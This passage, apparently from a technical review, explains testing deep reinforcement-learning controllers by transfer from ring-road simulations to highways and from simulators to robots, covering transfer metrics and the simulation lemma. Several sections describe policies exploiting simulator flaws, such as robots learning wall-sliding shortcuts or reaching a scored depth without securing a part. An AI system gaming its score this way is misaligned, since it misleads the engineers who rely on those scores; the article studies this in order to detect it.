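# Sim-to-real and topology transfer as robustness tests for deep reinforcement-learning controllers

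## Policies, simulators and the difference between closed and open networks

Deep reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. An engineer decides what the controller can sense, what it can do and how to score the result. A computer then adjusts a neural network over many attempts until the score stops rising. These attempts nearly always take place in a simulator, a computer model of the road or machine where the controller will later work. Every simulator leaves things out, so a high score there does not guarantee that the controller will perform well elsewhere.

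Researchers can test whether a trained controller depends on the details of its simulator by running it, with little or no change, on physical equipment (sim-to-real transfer) or on a network whose parts connect differently (topology transfer). Any behavior that still works after the move probably did not depend on those details. In traffic control, for example, researchers have trained driving controllers on a closed ring of road and then tried them on open highways.

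### One automated car in a line of traffic

In one example, a dense single lane holds 22 cars. People drive 21 of them, and the other drives itself. Human drivers tend to brake harder than the car ahead did, so small changes of speed grow into stop-and-go waves, which are bands of braking that travel backwards through the traffic. The self-driving car can only speed up or slow down, and its task is to make the waves die out.

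Researchers write a task like this as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything that matters about the system at one moment, here the positions and speeds of all 22 cars. The *action* is what the controller does, here the acceleration it asks for. The *transition* rule gives the odds of each possible next state, given the present state and the action; it contains the road, the physics and the habits of the 21 human drivers. "Markov" means that these odds depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the traffic got there. A *reward*, one number per time step, scores what happened, and the *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

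r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for such a car. Instead of the full state, it receives three numbers (the car's own speed, the difference in speed to the car ahead, and the gap between them) and returns an acceleration. A network with two hidden layers of three units each, about thirty adjustable numbers in all, was enough. The reward combined the average speed of all the cars with a penalty on acceleration. With γ at 0.999 and a time step of a tenth of a second, a reward 100 seconds away still counted for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, so training could favour actions whose benefits came much later.

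At the start of training, the adjustable numbers are arbitrary and the car drives badly. The training program runs an episode, records the car's observations, actions and rewards, and shifts the numbers so that actions that preceded high returns become more likely. It then repeats the process. Wu and colleagues had the automated car imitate a human driver for the first 75 seconds of each 300-second episode, so that a wave had formed before the policy took over.

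### Why the training happens in a simulator, and often a simple one

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, say that learning is kept inside simulators because real-world data are scarce and a bad action in the real world can do intolerable harm. In the ring experiment, Wu and colleagues used six million samples of a tenth of a second each, which is about 167 hours of driving, or nearly a week. Their simulator produced them in six hours on three laptop processors. Collecting them on a test track would have required 21 people to drive around the ring for all of that time, exposed to the automated car's mistakes as it learned.

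*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can repeat a test under identical conditions in simulation but not on physical robots.

None of this requires the simulator to be simple, but Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, make a good case for simplicity. A ring of cars runs quickly on a computer, which counts when a method needs millions of interactions, and other groups can rebuild it exactly. It also makes the reward easy to state. On a ring with a fixed number of cars the average gap cannot change, and so there is one speed at which equally spaced cars can all drive steadily, the uniform-flow speed. On a 260-metre ring, for example, 22 cars of 5 metres each leave 6.8 metres of free road per car, and with the driver model of Wu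 and colleagues the uniform-flow speed comes to 4.82 metres per second. Kreidieh and colleagues could therefore write their reward in one line:

r = −0.005 (v − V)² − 0.1 a²

Here v is the automated car's speed, V the uniform-flow speed and a the car's acceleration. The weights favour gentle driving, because an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared incurs the same penalty as a speed error of about 4.5 metres per second. For roads with on-ramps and off-ramps, by contrast, designers have mostly had to build rewards from rules of thumb, which may not suit another road.

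*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that very faithful simulation imposes real-world constraints too early and leaves the policy little room to explore. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and it accepts that transfer to hardware needs some realism. Its argument suggests that a simple simulator may have training benefits beyond needing less computation.

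Flow, the open-source framework in which Wu and colleagues simulated their ring road, made it easy to pose such tasks on many kinds of road. It connects an existing traffic simulator, SUMO, to standard reinforcement-learning software and splits a traffic task into modules such as the road network, the vehicles, what each controller observes, the control rules and the reward. A researcher can replace the ring with a figure of eight, a merge, a highway with inflow or a street map without changing the other modules. Testing topology transfer therefore takes little extra work, provided that the policy's inputs still make sense on the new road.

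### The ring road and the open highway

The ring became an established test case because of a physical experiment. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 kilometres per hour and follow the car ahead safely. The track was flat, with one uniform lane and no obstacles. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but small differences in the gaps between cars began to grow, and about three minutes after the start several cars had to stop completely. The jam contained five cars and moved backwards round the track at roughly 20 kilometres per hour, as cars joined at the back and left at the front. Cars outside the jam drove at about 40 kilometres per hour.

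Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that a bottleneck such as an on-ramp or a tunnel triggers a jam but is not its essential cause. Once the density passes a critical value, ordinary driving is enough to cause one. Their best evidence that the ring resembles a real road is the backward speed of the jam, which matches measurements on highways, including an aerial photograph from 1967. But the ring held about 96 cars per kilometre, whereas jams on the freeway whose data they plotted began at nearly 25. The experiment supports the ring as a model of how waves arise, but it did not test any controller, so it leaves open whether a remedy for jams that works on the ring works elsewhere.

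The ring is a *closed network*, which no cars enter or leave. A highway is an *open network*, with inflow at one end, outflow at the other and usually ramps in between. The two differ in their *boundary conditions*, the rules for what happens at the edges of the simulated system. On the ring, a car that reaches the 230-metre mark is back at zero. On a simulated highway, the modeller has to decide how many cars arrive, how fast, and how freely they can leave. Kreidieh and colleagues used a model of the I-210, a highway in Los Angeles, in which restricted outflow causes the stop-and-go traffic.

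On the ring, the experimenter sets the traffic density and the automated car cannot change it. On the highway, density depends on demand, on the ramps and partly on the automated cars themselves, because a car that hangs back delays everyone behind it. Kreidieh and colleagues found no uniform-flow speed to aim for on the I-210, and scored their policies there by the time cars spent standing still. Lane changes add a disturbance that is absent from a single-lane ring, because a car that cuts in immediately shrinks the gap ahead.

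Open and closed networks also differ in where a disturbance travels. On a highway, a driver who brakes affects the traffic behind, and the effect keeps moving away. On a small ring, the cars behind the automated car are also the cars ahead of it, so the effect of its braking passes back through 21 drivers and reaches the car directly in front. Human driving lacks string stability (a speed disturbance grows as it passes from car to car), so the disturbance may be larger when it returns than when the automated car caused it.

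### Changes of parameters, topology and medium

Moving a policy from one environment to another can involve a change of parameters, topology or medium. A change of *parameters* keeps every part and connection in the system but alters some of their values. For example, drivers may react more erratically, a tyre may grip less, or the ring may be 20 metres longer. A change of *topology* alters which parts there are and how they connect, as when a road gains a lane or a ramp, or the number of controlled vehicles rises. A change of *medium* moves the policy from the simulator to hardware.

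Parameters, topology and medium can each change without the others. Wu and colleagues trained some of their policies with perfectly regular simulated drivers, then tested them on the same ring, with the same number of cars, but with drivers whose acceleration varied at random. They were surprised that the policies still smoothed the traffic. For topology, *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021) describes policies that learned to drive automated cars through a pair of neighbouring intersections and then worked, in simulation, on a grid of nine, where they did better than the baseline methods. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) changed the medium by transferring a traffic-control policy, according to its title, from a simulator to a scale model of a city. The builders of such a model can copy the street plan exactly but not every friction value and delay, so a change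 of medium nearly always changes some parameters too.

Transfer tests often change more than one thing at once. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) transfers a traffic-light policy from a simulated road network in the Chinese city of Qinzhou to one in Lianyungang. The two networks differ in both traffic and how their streets connect, so a loss of performance after the transfer has at least two possible causes.

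The distinction between parameters and topology is not always sharp. Wu and colleagues varied traffic density by changing the length of the ring, and remark that they could have changed the number of cars instead. To a policy that observes only its own speed and the car ahead, the two changes might be almost indistinguishable. In other experiments, however, they gave the policy the position and speed of every car in the network. Such a policy has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot run on a road with more cars unless someone redesigns it.

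### Zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning

After transfer to the target environment, a policy can stay fixed or keep learning. *Zero-shot transfer* means that the policy works in the target environment without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the setting strictly, ruling out both additional training in the target environment and any data from it. A policy with memory may still use earlier observations to adjust its behaviour during a run, but its weights don't change. *Fine-tuning* updates the weights by resuming training in the target environment from where it stopped in the source.

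Fine-tuning is often the sensible engineering choice. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle-accelerator control, recommends a small amount of further training on the real machine where real data are costly but obtainable. An accelerator drifts with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while its simulator stays the same, so a policy that fitted the machine last year may not fit it now. However, performance after fine-tuning is a much weaker test of what the policy originally learned than performance without it, because a policy that does well after a day of extra training on the highway may have learned a great deal or almost nothing on the ring.

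Zero-shot claims also need care. Kreidieh and colleagues moved their policies to the I-210 model without further training and call this zero-shot transfer. Before training, though, they had chosen ring lengths to match the densities expected there, and they had counted lane changes in the I-210 simulation to decide how often cars should appear and vanish on the ring. Because the source was built with data from the target, the transfer was not zero-shot under the strict definition of Kirk and colleagues. Tuning the source this way is reasonable for a particular highway, but it makes the result weaker evidence about highways that nobody measured beforehand.

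### How a good score can rest on an accident of the simulator

Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether it relies on a fact about traffic or a quirk of the software, because both are equally reliable inside the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform superbly in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies", and this would not show in the training score.

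The ring offers an opportunity of this kind even if the software has no errors. At the wave speed that Sugiyama and colleagues measured, a disturbance travels around a 230-metre track in about 41 seconds. With the discount factor that Wu and colleagues used, rewards that far ahead still count for more than half their value. Training can therefore favour a policy that slows down partly because doing so affects the cars in front, through all the cars behind. Kreidieh and colleagues list this coupling among the features of small rings that may mislead a policy. Slowing down does not have this effect on a highway, because the disturbance never comes back around.

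The score may also measure the wrong thing. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to insert a part. The simulator counts a success when the part reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. The policy has then learned to reach the depth that the score rewards, but not to secure the part.

Ordinary testing in reinforcement learning does little to expose such dependence. Kirk and colleagues observe that much research evaluates a policy in the same environment it was trained in, whereas other branches of machine learning keep training and test data apart. They cite policies that perform badly after slight changes to the environment, and often fail when only the random starting conditions are new. The usual countermeasure is to vary the simulator during training, which is known as domain randomisation. Wu and colleagues did this by drawing ring lengths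 between 220 and 270 metres, and their policies then kept traffic near the uniform-flow speed on rings from 210 to 290 metres. But all of those roads were rings, so the variation did nothing to discourage the policy from relying on the closed loop.

More accurate prediction does not guarantee that policies will transfer, either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a four-legged robot's movement. The published recording lasts 200 seconds and contains no falls, so a simulator trained on it has little basis for predicting one. Singh trained policies inside such simulators and moved them to a conventional physics model. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. One of these simulators predicted the physics model's next step more accurately than the published simulator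 whose policies did walk. The tests cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran none of them on hardware.

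## How transfer is measured

A policy that moves from a ring road to a highway nearly always gets a different score there. The new score means little until the tester knows what other controllers achieve on the same highway. In an invented example, a policy scores 95 on the ring where it trained and 72 on the highway. With human drivers alone the highway scores 60, and a policy that trained on the highway from the start scores 80. Let S be the transferred policy's score in the source, T its score in the target, B the baseline score in the target and L the score of the locally trained policy. Then:

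raw drop = S − T = 95 − 72 = 23

transfer gap = L − T = 80 − 72 = 8

share of the attainable gain retained = (T − B) / (L − B) = 12 / 20 = 60 per cent

### Drop, gap and retained gain

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the raw drop, on condition that the tester applies one metric in the same way in both places. The ring reward of Kreidieh and colleagues cannot meet that condition, because it contains a uniform-flow speed that their open highway lacks. Even where a tester can calculate the raw drop, it confuses a weak policy with a harder task. It has two parts:

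S − T = (S − L) + (L − T) = 15 + 8

The 15 points come from the difference between the roads, since even a policy that trained on the highway gets no further than 80. Only the other 8 points are a loss from transfer. (This assumes that both training runs went about equally well.)

The confusion can also make a bad policy look good. A car that scores 55 on both roads has a raw drop of zero, even though the highway would flow better without it. Da and colleagues rate the method with the smaller absolute drop as better at transfer, provided the difference is large compared with the variation between runs. By that rule, this car beats the policy that scores 95 and 72, which has a drop of 23.

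The retained share avoids this because every term in it is a score from the target. It is the fraction of the available improvement that the ring-trained policy achieves. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a nonzero constant, leaves it unchanged. It falls below zero when the policy does worse than the baseline, and it can exceed 100 per cent if local training went badly. It becomes unreliable when the local score L and the baseline B are close. With a baseline of 78 and a local score of 80, a one-point measurement error in T shifts the result by 50 percentage points.

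Calculating the retained share also requires training a policy in the target. This is practical when the target is another simulator. On a public road or a physical robot, the local score is usually missing because the simulator was used to avoid training there. Testers can then only compare the policy with the baseline, T − B, which shows whether the policy helps but not how much better another policy could do.

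All these formulas have the weaknesses of the score they are computed from. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some kinds of failure matter far more than others in deployment. Cumulative reward records partial progress but is hard to compare between studies that define their rewards differently.

### Learning after the move

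If the policy keeps training in the target, its score becomes a curve. Write h(t) for the average score after t steps of training there. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe several ways to compare the curve of a transferred policy with that of a policy that starts from scratch. Two of them are:

initial advantage = h(0) with transfer − h(0) from scratch

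time to threshold = the smallest t at which h(t) ≥ δ

Here δ is a score the tester picks in advance. Taylor and Stone call the initial advantage the "jumpstart". Measuring it only requires testing each policy before training in the target starts, whereas measuring the time to threshold requires regular tests during training. For example, *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) ran 50 test episodes before training and again after every 1 per cent of it, so its curves included the zero-shot score.

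The initial advantage can overstate how well a policy transfers, because it compares the policy with an untrained network, which drives badly. If an untrained network scored 20 on the invented highway, the ring policy would have an initial advantage of 52 points, though it beats the human drivers by only 12. Taylor and Stone add that the measure ignores learning, since it covers only performance before training starts.

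Time to threshold captures learning, but it depends heavily on the threshold δ. The ring policy in the example needs no training to reach a threshold of 70, but it might need nearly as much as a new policy to reach 79 if the behavior it learned on the ring is hard to undo. Taylor and Stone suggest testing a range of thresholds, though this gives a curve instead of a single number.

One version of the transfer ratio divides the extra area under the transferred policy's learning curve by the area under the curve of a policy trained without transfer. If the total areas are 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. If a change to the reward added 500 to both areas, the ratio would fall to 0.5 even though neither policy behaved differently. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same term for the ratio of the two policies' final scores.

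Measurements of transfer also differ in whether they count the source training. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, use the term *weak transfer* when the source training is left out because it has already been done, and *strong transfer* when it is included. Wu and colleagues used six million samples on the ring. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a highway policy needs ten million samples from scratch and five million when it starts from the ring policy. Transfer saves five million samples if the ring training is left out, but including it brings the total to 11 million, one million more than training from scratch. The result also depends on the unit, because a ring sample takes less computation than a highway sample. The same experiment might therefore use more samples but less computer time. Most of the methods that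 Taylor and Stone surveyed ignored the source training, even though a person had chosen the source task to speed up the learning.

Ignoring the source cost is reasonable when the policy already exists. It hardly matters for a robustness test, which relies on the zero-shot score.

### Does the simulator rank policies as reality does?

An engineer with several candidate policies may be less interested in how far each score falls than in whether the best one in the simulator is still the best one outside it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a measure for this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores sᵢ and their real scores rᵢ:

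SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

The bars denote averages over the policies. A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also have proportionally higher real ones. A value near 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

Kadian and colleagues compared real and simulated runs of a small wheeled robot that has to reach a given point in a room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. Nine policies, which differed in their sensors and training settings, drove the same routes in the laboratory and the simulator. Each policy made 45 real and 45 simulated runs, 810 in all, and the real runs took 40.5 hours.

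The first simulation tests used nearly the same settings as a 2019 public navigation competition. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success was 0.18. For a score that also rewards short paths, the SRCC was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality.

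Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The physical robot stops when it touches something. Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements, without retraining any policy or repeating any physical run. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no noise, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of swapped pairs fell to five.

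The improvement is believable because it is large and has a clear physical cause, but the exact figures are less reliable. Kadian and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine policies, so a new set of policies would probably give a lower one. The correlation of 0.844 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine policies. By a standard approximation, its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The best noise level was zero, although real robots do not move perfectly, which led Kadian and colleagues to suspect that their noise model was wrong.

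SRCC can be high even when policies perform much worse in reality. If every policy scored exactly 40 points less, the correlation would be perfect. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot in a learned simulator, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average raw drop (simulated minus real success rate).

Correlation also doesn't show how far apart misranked policies are in real performance. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to measure this. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 30 and 70 per cent therefore adds a lot to the MMRV, while swapping two with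 rates of 50 and 52 per cent adds almost nothing and may only reflect noise in the physical trials.

The two measures now often appear together, sometimes with a Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks of the scores, not the distances between them. *H2RBench* (2026) reports all three over 16 combinations of method and task. The SRCC also remains in use under its own name. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) calculates it across simulated objects instead of policies, to check whether an object that is easy to handle in simulation is also easy to handle in reality.

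*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared robot-testing project. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real trials, and their correlations were still positive but had wider error bars. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares the ranking of eight policies in a neural-network simulator with their real RoboArena ranking, and finds that the correlation rose with the number of trials. A low correlation may therefore mean a bad simulator or too few trials.

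*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared how five policies ranked in three simulators and in reality on the same nine tabletop tasks. The policies were neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The average Spearman correlations between the simulated and real rankings were 0.400, 0.575 and 0.700, but the correlations varied widely with the test conditions. One simulator, VLA-Arena, reproduced the real ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions (1.000), but its ranking was uncorrelated with the real one when they changed the lighting and image quality (0.000). With only five policies, though, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9.

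These formulas also apply when both environments are simulated. A researcher could train a dozen policies on a ring, score them all on a simulated highway and calculate the same correlation. The result would show whether performance on the ring is a good basis for choosing between policies, but not whether any of them retains its performance on the highway.

### Maps of success over problem size

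A single number for the target also doesn't show where in the target a policy works. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead maps where the policy works. Its problem comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. A program searches for a controller that prevents collisions between landing aircraft, and a learned policy chooses which possibility the program examines next. The size of the problem depends on n, the number of aircraft trying to land, and k, the number of altitude levels available. Adding aircraft adds parts to the system, so it changes the topology in the sense used for traffic.

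Training on large problems takes too much computation because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ubukata and colleagues therefore trained on six small problem sizes, with two or three aircraft and one to three levels. For each size, they trained ten policies from different random starting points. They then tested the policies, without further training, on every combination of 1 to 15 aircraft and 1 to 15 levels, for a total of 225 problems. A problem counted as solved if the search found a valid controller within 10,000 steps.

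Each of the six policies with published maps succeeded only in a narrow diagonal band around its training size. Outside the band, performance fell sharply, often to complete failure. The bands also differed, so a policy trained with two aircraft and one level did well in different parts of the grid from one trained with three of each. An average over all 225 problems would have hidden these patterns, since a policy that solves everything in one corner can have the same average as one that solves a few problems in every part of the grid.

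The fixed limit of 10,000 steps creates the same difficulty as the raw drop, because a blank area on the map may mark problems that no policy could solve in time. Ubukata and colleagues provide a partial check. They combined several policies by averaging their action preferences at each step, and the combinations solved considerably more problems than any single policy. Most of the gain came from the first two or three policies combined. The extra problems were therefore solvable within the limit, so the single policies failed on them because they did not transfer. The study covers one benchmark with two size parameters, and maps for other systems may have a different shape.

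The traffic equivalent would be a grid of, for example, inflow against penetration rate, with the policy's score in each cell. Filling the grid takes many more runs than a single test, but it shows how far conditions can differ from those in training before the policy stops working.

### Baselines, factors and sample size

The retained share depends on the baseline as much as on the policy. The invented example used traffic with only human drivers as the baseline. If a simple hand-written speed rule scored 70 on the same highway and became the baseline, the ring policy would retain 2 of the 10 points above it, or 20 per cent, and the case for training a neural network would be weak. With a baseline of zero, the share would be 90 per cent. A fair baseline is the best controller that someone could install without the learned policy.

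Kadian and colleagues compared their navigation policies with a robot that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. They gave this robot a complete map and perfect wall-following, neither of which the learned policies had. In simulated buildings it scored 0.46 on the path measure, against 0.59 for one of the learned policies, and on routes longer than 10 metres it scored 0.05 against 0.23. The learned policy scored higher with less information, so the comparison is stronger evidence for learning than a win over random movement would have been.

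Testers must also decide how much to change at once. Changing everything together resembles real use, but makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in score. Testing one change at a time identifies causes but can miss failures that occur only in combination. For example, a policy may work with erratic drivers on a ring and with regular drivers on a highway, but fail when erratic drivers meet a merge. A full design tests every combination. Two roads and two kinds of driver require only four tests, but ten factors with two settings each require 1,024. A practical compromise is to test each change alone, then all of them together, and to look for combined effects if the losses from the individual changes do not add up to the total loss.

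Testing each change separately can also reveal faults in the simulator. In *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects reduced the real robots' performance most, followed by a changed layout. In the VLA-Arena comparison, a changed layout was by far the most damaging, so an engineer who relied on that simulator would have worked on the wrong weakness.

When a transfer to hardware fails, some checks can narrow down the cause without a new set of trials. One check replays the recorded commands of a real run in the simulator and measures how far the simulated motion departs from the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues call the average squared difference the offline replay error. *Physical AI* recommends this check for finding errors in the simulated physics. A small replay error doesn't guarantee successful transfer, because the replayed commands are fixed, while a working policy reacts to each deviation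 and can make a small error grow. *Physical AI* also recommends breaking the results down by condition to find out whether failures cluster on unfamiliar objects or starting positions.

Both training and testing involve randomness, and repeating one many times does not make up for repeating the other too little. Ubukata and colleagues stress that policies trained with identical settings can differ markedly in ability because they happened to explore differently. A thousand test runs of one policy therefore give a precise measure of that policy, but not of how well another policy trained the same way would perform. Earlier work on their problem trained many policies and kept the best, which is sensible for someone who needs one good policy. But the best of ten policies is not a fair estimate of what the method usually produces, and the tester should score the chosen policy again on problems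 not used to choose it.

The number of test runs limits how low a failure rate an evaluation can establish. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 3/n for large n. Thirty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent, and lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. *A Practical Recipe* used five real runs for each combination of policy, task and change, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Pooling the nine tasks makes the averages more precise, but not the figures for single tasks.

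Comparisons between policies need large samples too. With the 45 real runs that Kadian and colleagues gave each policy, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. Some of the swapped pairs in their ranking may therefore be due to chance. The calculation treats the runs as independent, which probably understates the error because three runs follow each route.

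According to Da and colleagues, tests in a second simulator are cheaper and safer than full-scale physical tests but less realistic, and scaled-down physical tests lie in between. Large samples are therefore easiest to get from the least realistic tests. Good average scores can also hide bad behaviour under rare inputs. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller for circular roads whose total reward in normal traffic fell by at most 1 per cent, although particular combinations of speeds and positions made it cause congestion or a crash.

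## What theory predicts when a closed loop becomes an open road

Reinforcement-learning theory gives a general bound on how much performance a policy can lose in transfer, but the bound is almost useless for traffic. Car-following theory covers far fewer cases and makes much more definite predictions about what changes when a ring becomes an open road.

### A general bound on the loss

The general result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares two Markov decision processes that share their states, actions and rewards but have slightly different transition rules. Every reward lies between 0 and R. For every state and action, the two rules differ by at most ε in *total variation*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one set of odds into the other. For example, if the driver ahead brakes hard in the next step with a probability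 of 3 per cent in the simulator and 4 per cent on the road, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. According to the lemma, the values of the same policy in the two environments differ by at most

γεR / (1 − γ)²

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the largest difference between the two values over all starting states. Each value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel. The averages can differ because up to ε of the probability goes to different next states. All values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so this costs at most εR/(1 − γ). The next states may also have different values in the two environments, which adds at most D. Therefore

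D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible value is R/(1 − γ) = 100, so a policy with a value of 100 in the simulator might have a value of only 1 in the target. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Wu and colleagues used on their ring, the bound is 9,990, which exceeds the highest possible value of 1,000.

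Part of the weakness lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it adds a fresh error at every step, even when the errors already add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which leads to the bound

R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

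In the example, the bound is 49.7 instead of 99. With γ = 0.999, it is 909 out of a possible 1,000. Nobody can tighten the bound without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, the process stays in a rewarding state forever in one environment, while in the other it has a probability ε at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way back. A crash fits this description, but a traffic wave that dissolves after a few minutes does not, so the real loss in traffic may be much smaller than the bound.

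The lemma compares one policy in two environments, so it does not directly bound the transfer gap. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the source falls short of the best policy for the target by at most twice their bound. In the example, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100.

Differences in reward add less error. If the rewards differ by at most δ per step, the original lemma adds δ/(1 − γ), which has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case transition error with one measured over the recorded data. This version adds a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data. The added term can be large if the evaluated policy drives very differently from the recorded drivers.

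Total variation is also a poor measure of distance for traffic. Wu and colleagues trained some policies among deterministic simulated drivers, so the next state was certain. If a second simulator places one car a millimetre further on, the total variation between the two next-state distributions is 1, its maximum. At γ = 0.99, even the improved bound is then 99 out of a possible 100.

The lemma doesn't directly apply when the topology changes. It subtracts the probability of moving from one state to another in the target from the same probability in the source, so both environments need the same states. The state of a 22-car ring is 22 positions and 22 speeds, while a highway with ramps has a changing number of cars. Both could be described as lists of any length, but a car at the end of the ring returns to the start, while a car at the end of the highway leaves. The next states therefore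 differ, and ε is again 1. Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, which can compare processes with different state spaces, but using one here would require calculating it for two traffic systems with dozens of continuous variables each.

### Two models of a driver

Most theoretical work on traffic waves starts from a formula for one driver's acceleration. Kreidieh and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model for their simulated human drivers:

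acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/h)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v(v − v_L) / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the driver's speed, v_L the speed of the car ahead and h the gap between them. On an empty road the driver accelerates at up to a until reaching the preferred speed v₀. In traffic, the driver wants a gap s*, made up of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing in on a slower car. The constant b is a comfortable rate of braking. Kreidieh and colleagues set v₀ to 30 metres per second, T to 1 second, a to 1.3 and b to 2.0 metres per second squared, and s₀ to 2 metres, then added random noise to the acceleration. A driver at 10 metres per second behind a car at the same speed wants a gap of 12 metres. If the car ahead is doing only 5, the desired gap grows to 27.5 metres. (Kreidieh and colleagues print the speed difference the other way round, which must be a slip, because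 drivers would then want less room when closing in.)

The *optimal velocity model* is easier to analyse. In the form that Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Rings on Highways*, use for human drivers, leaving out reaction time for now, it is

acceleration = α(V(h) − v) + β(v_L − v)

V(h) is the speed that the driver considers right for a gap h. It rises from zero at small gaps to the speed limit at large ones. The constant α measures how strongly the driver corrects towards that speed, and β how strongly the driver matches the speed of the car ahead. Piccoli (2023) notes in *Control of multi-agent systems* that in a simple model that only matches speeds, a driver who is dangerously close to the car ahead does nothing as long as both go equally fast. Piccoli simulated 22 cars on a ring with a related combination of the two responses, and stop-and-go waves appeared and persisted.

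### How a disturbance grows from car to car

Suppose all cars drive steadily at speed v* with gap h*, so that V(h*) = v*. Let x be a small change in one driver's gap, u a small change in that driver's speed and u_L a small change in the speed of the car ahead. Near the steady state, V can be replaced by a straight line with slope V′, measured at h*. The driver's behaviour is then

dx/dt = u_L − u

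du/dt = α(V′x − u) + β(u_L − u)

For disturbances that vary in time as eˢᵗ, differentiation becomes multiplication by s. The first equation gives x = (u_L − u)/s. Putting this into the second and collecting terms gives the *transfer function* from leader to follower:

Γ(s) = u/u_L = (βs + αV′) / (s² + (α + β)s + αV′)

If the leader's speed oscillates steadily with angular frequency ω, then s = iω, and the size of Γ(iω) is the *gain*, the follower's oscillation divided by the leader's. String stability requires a gain of at most 1 at every frequency. Squaring the top and bottom of the fraction and comparing them reduces this to

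ω² + α(α + 2β − 2V′) ≥ 0 for every ω > 0

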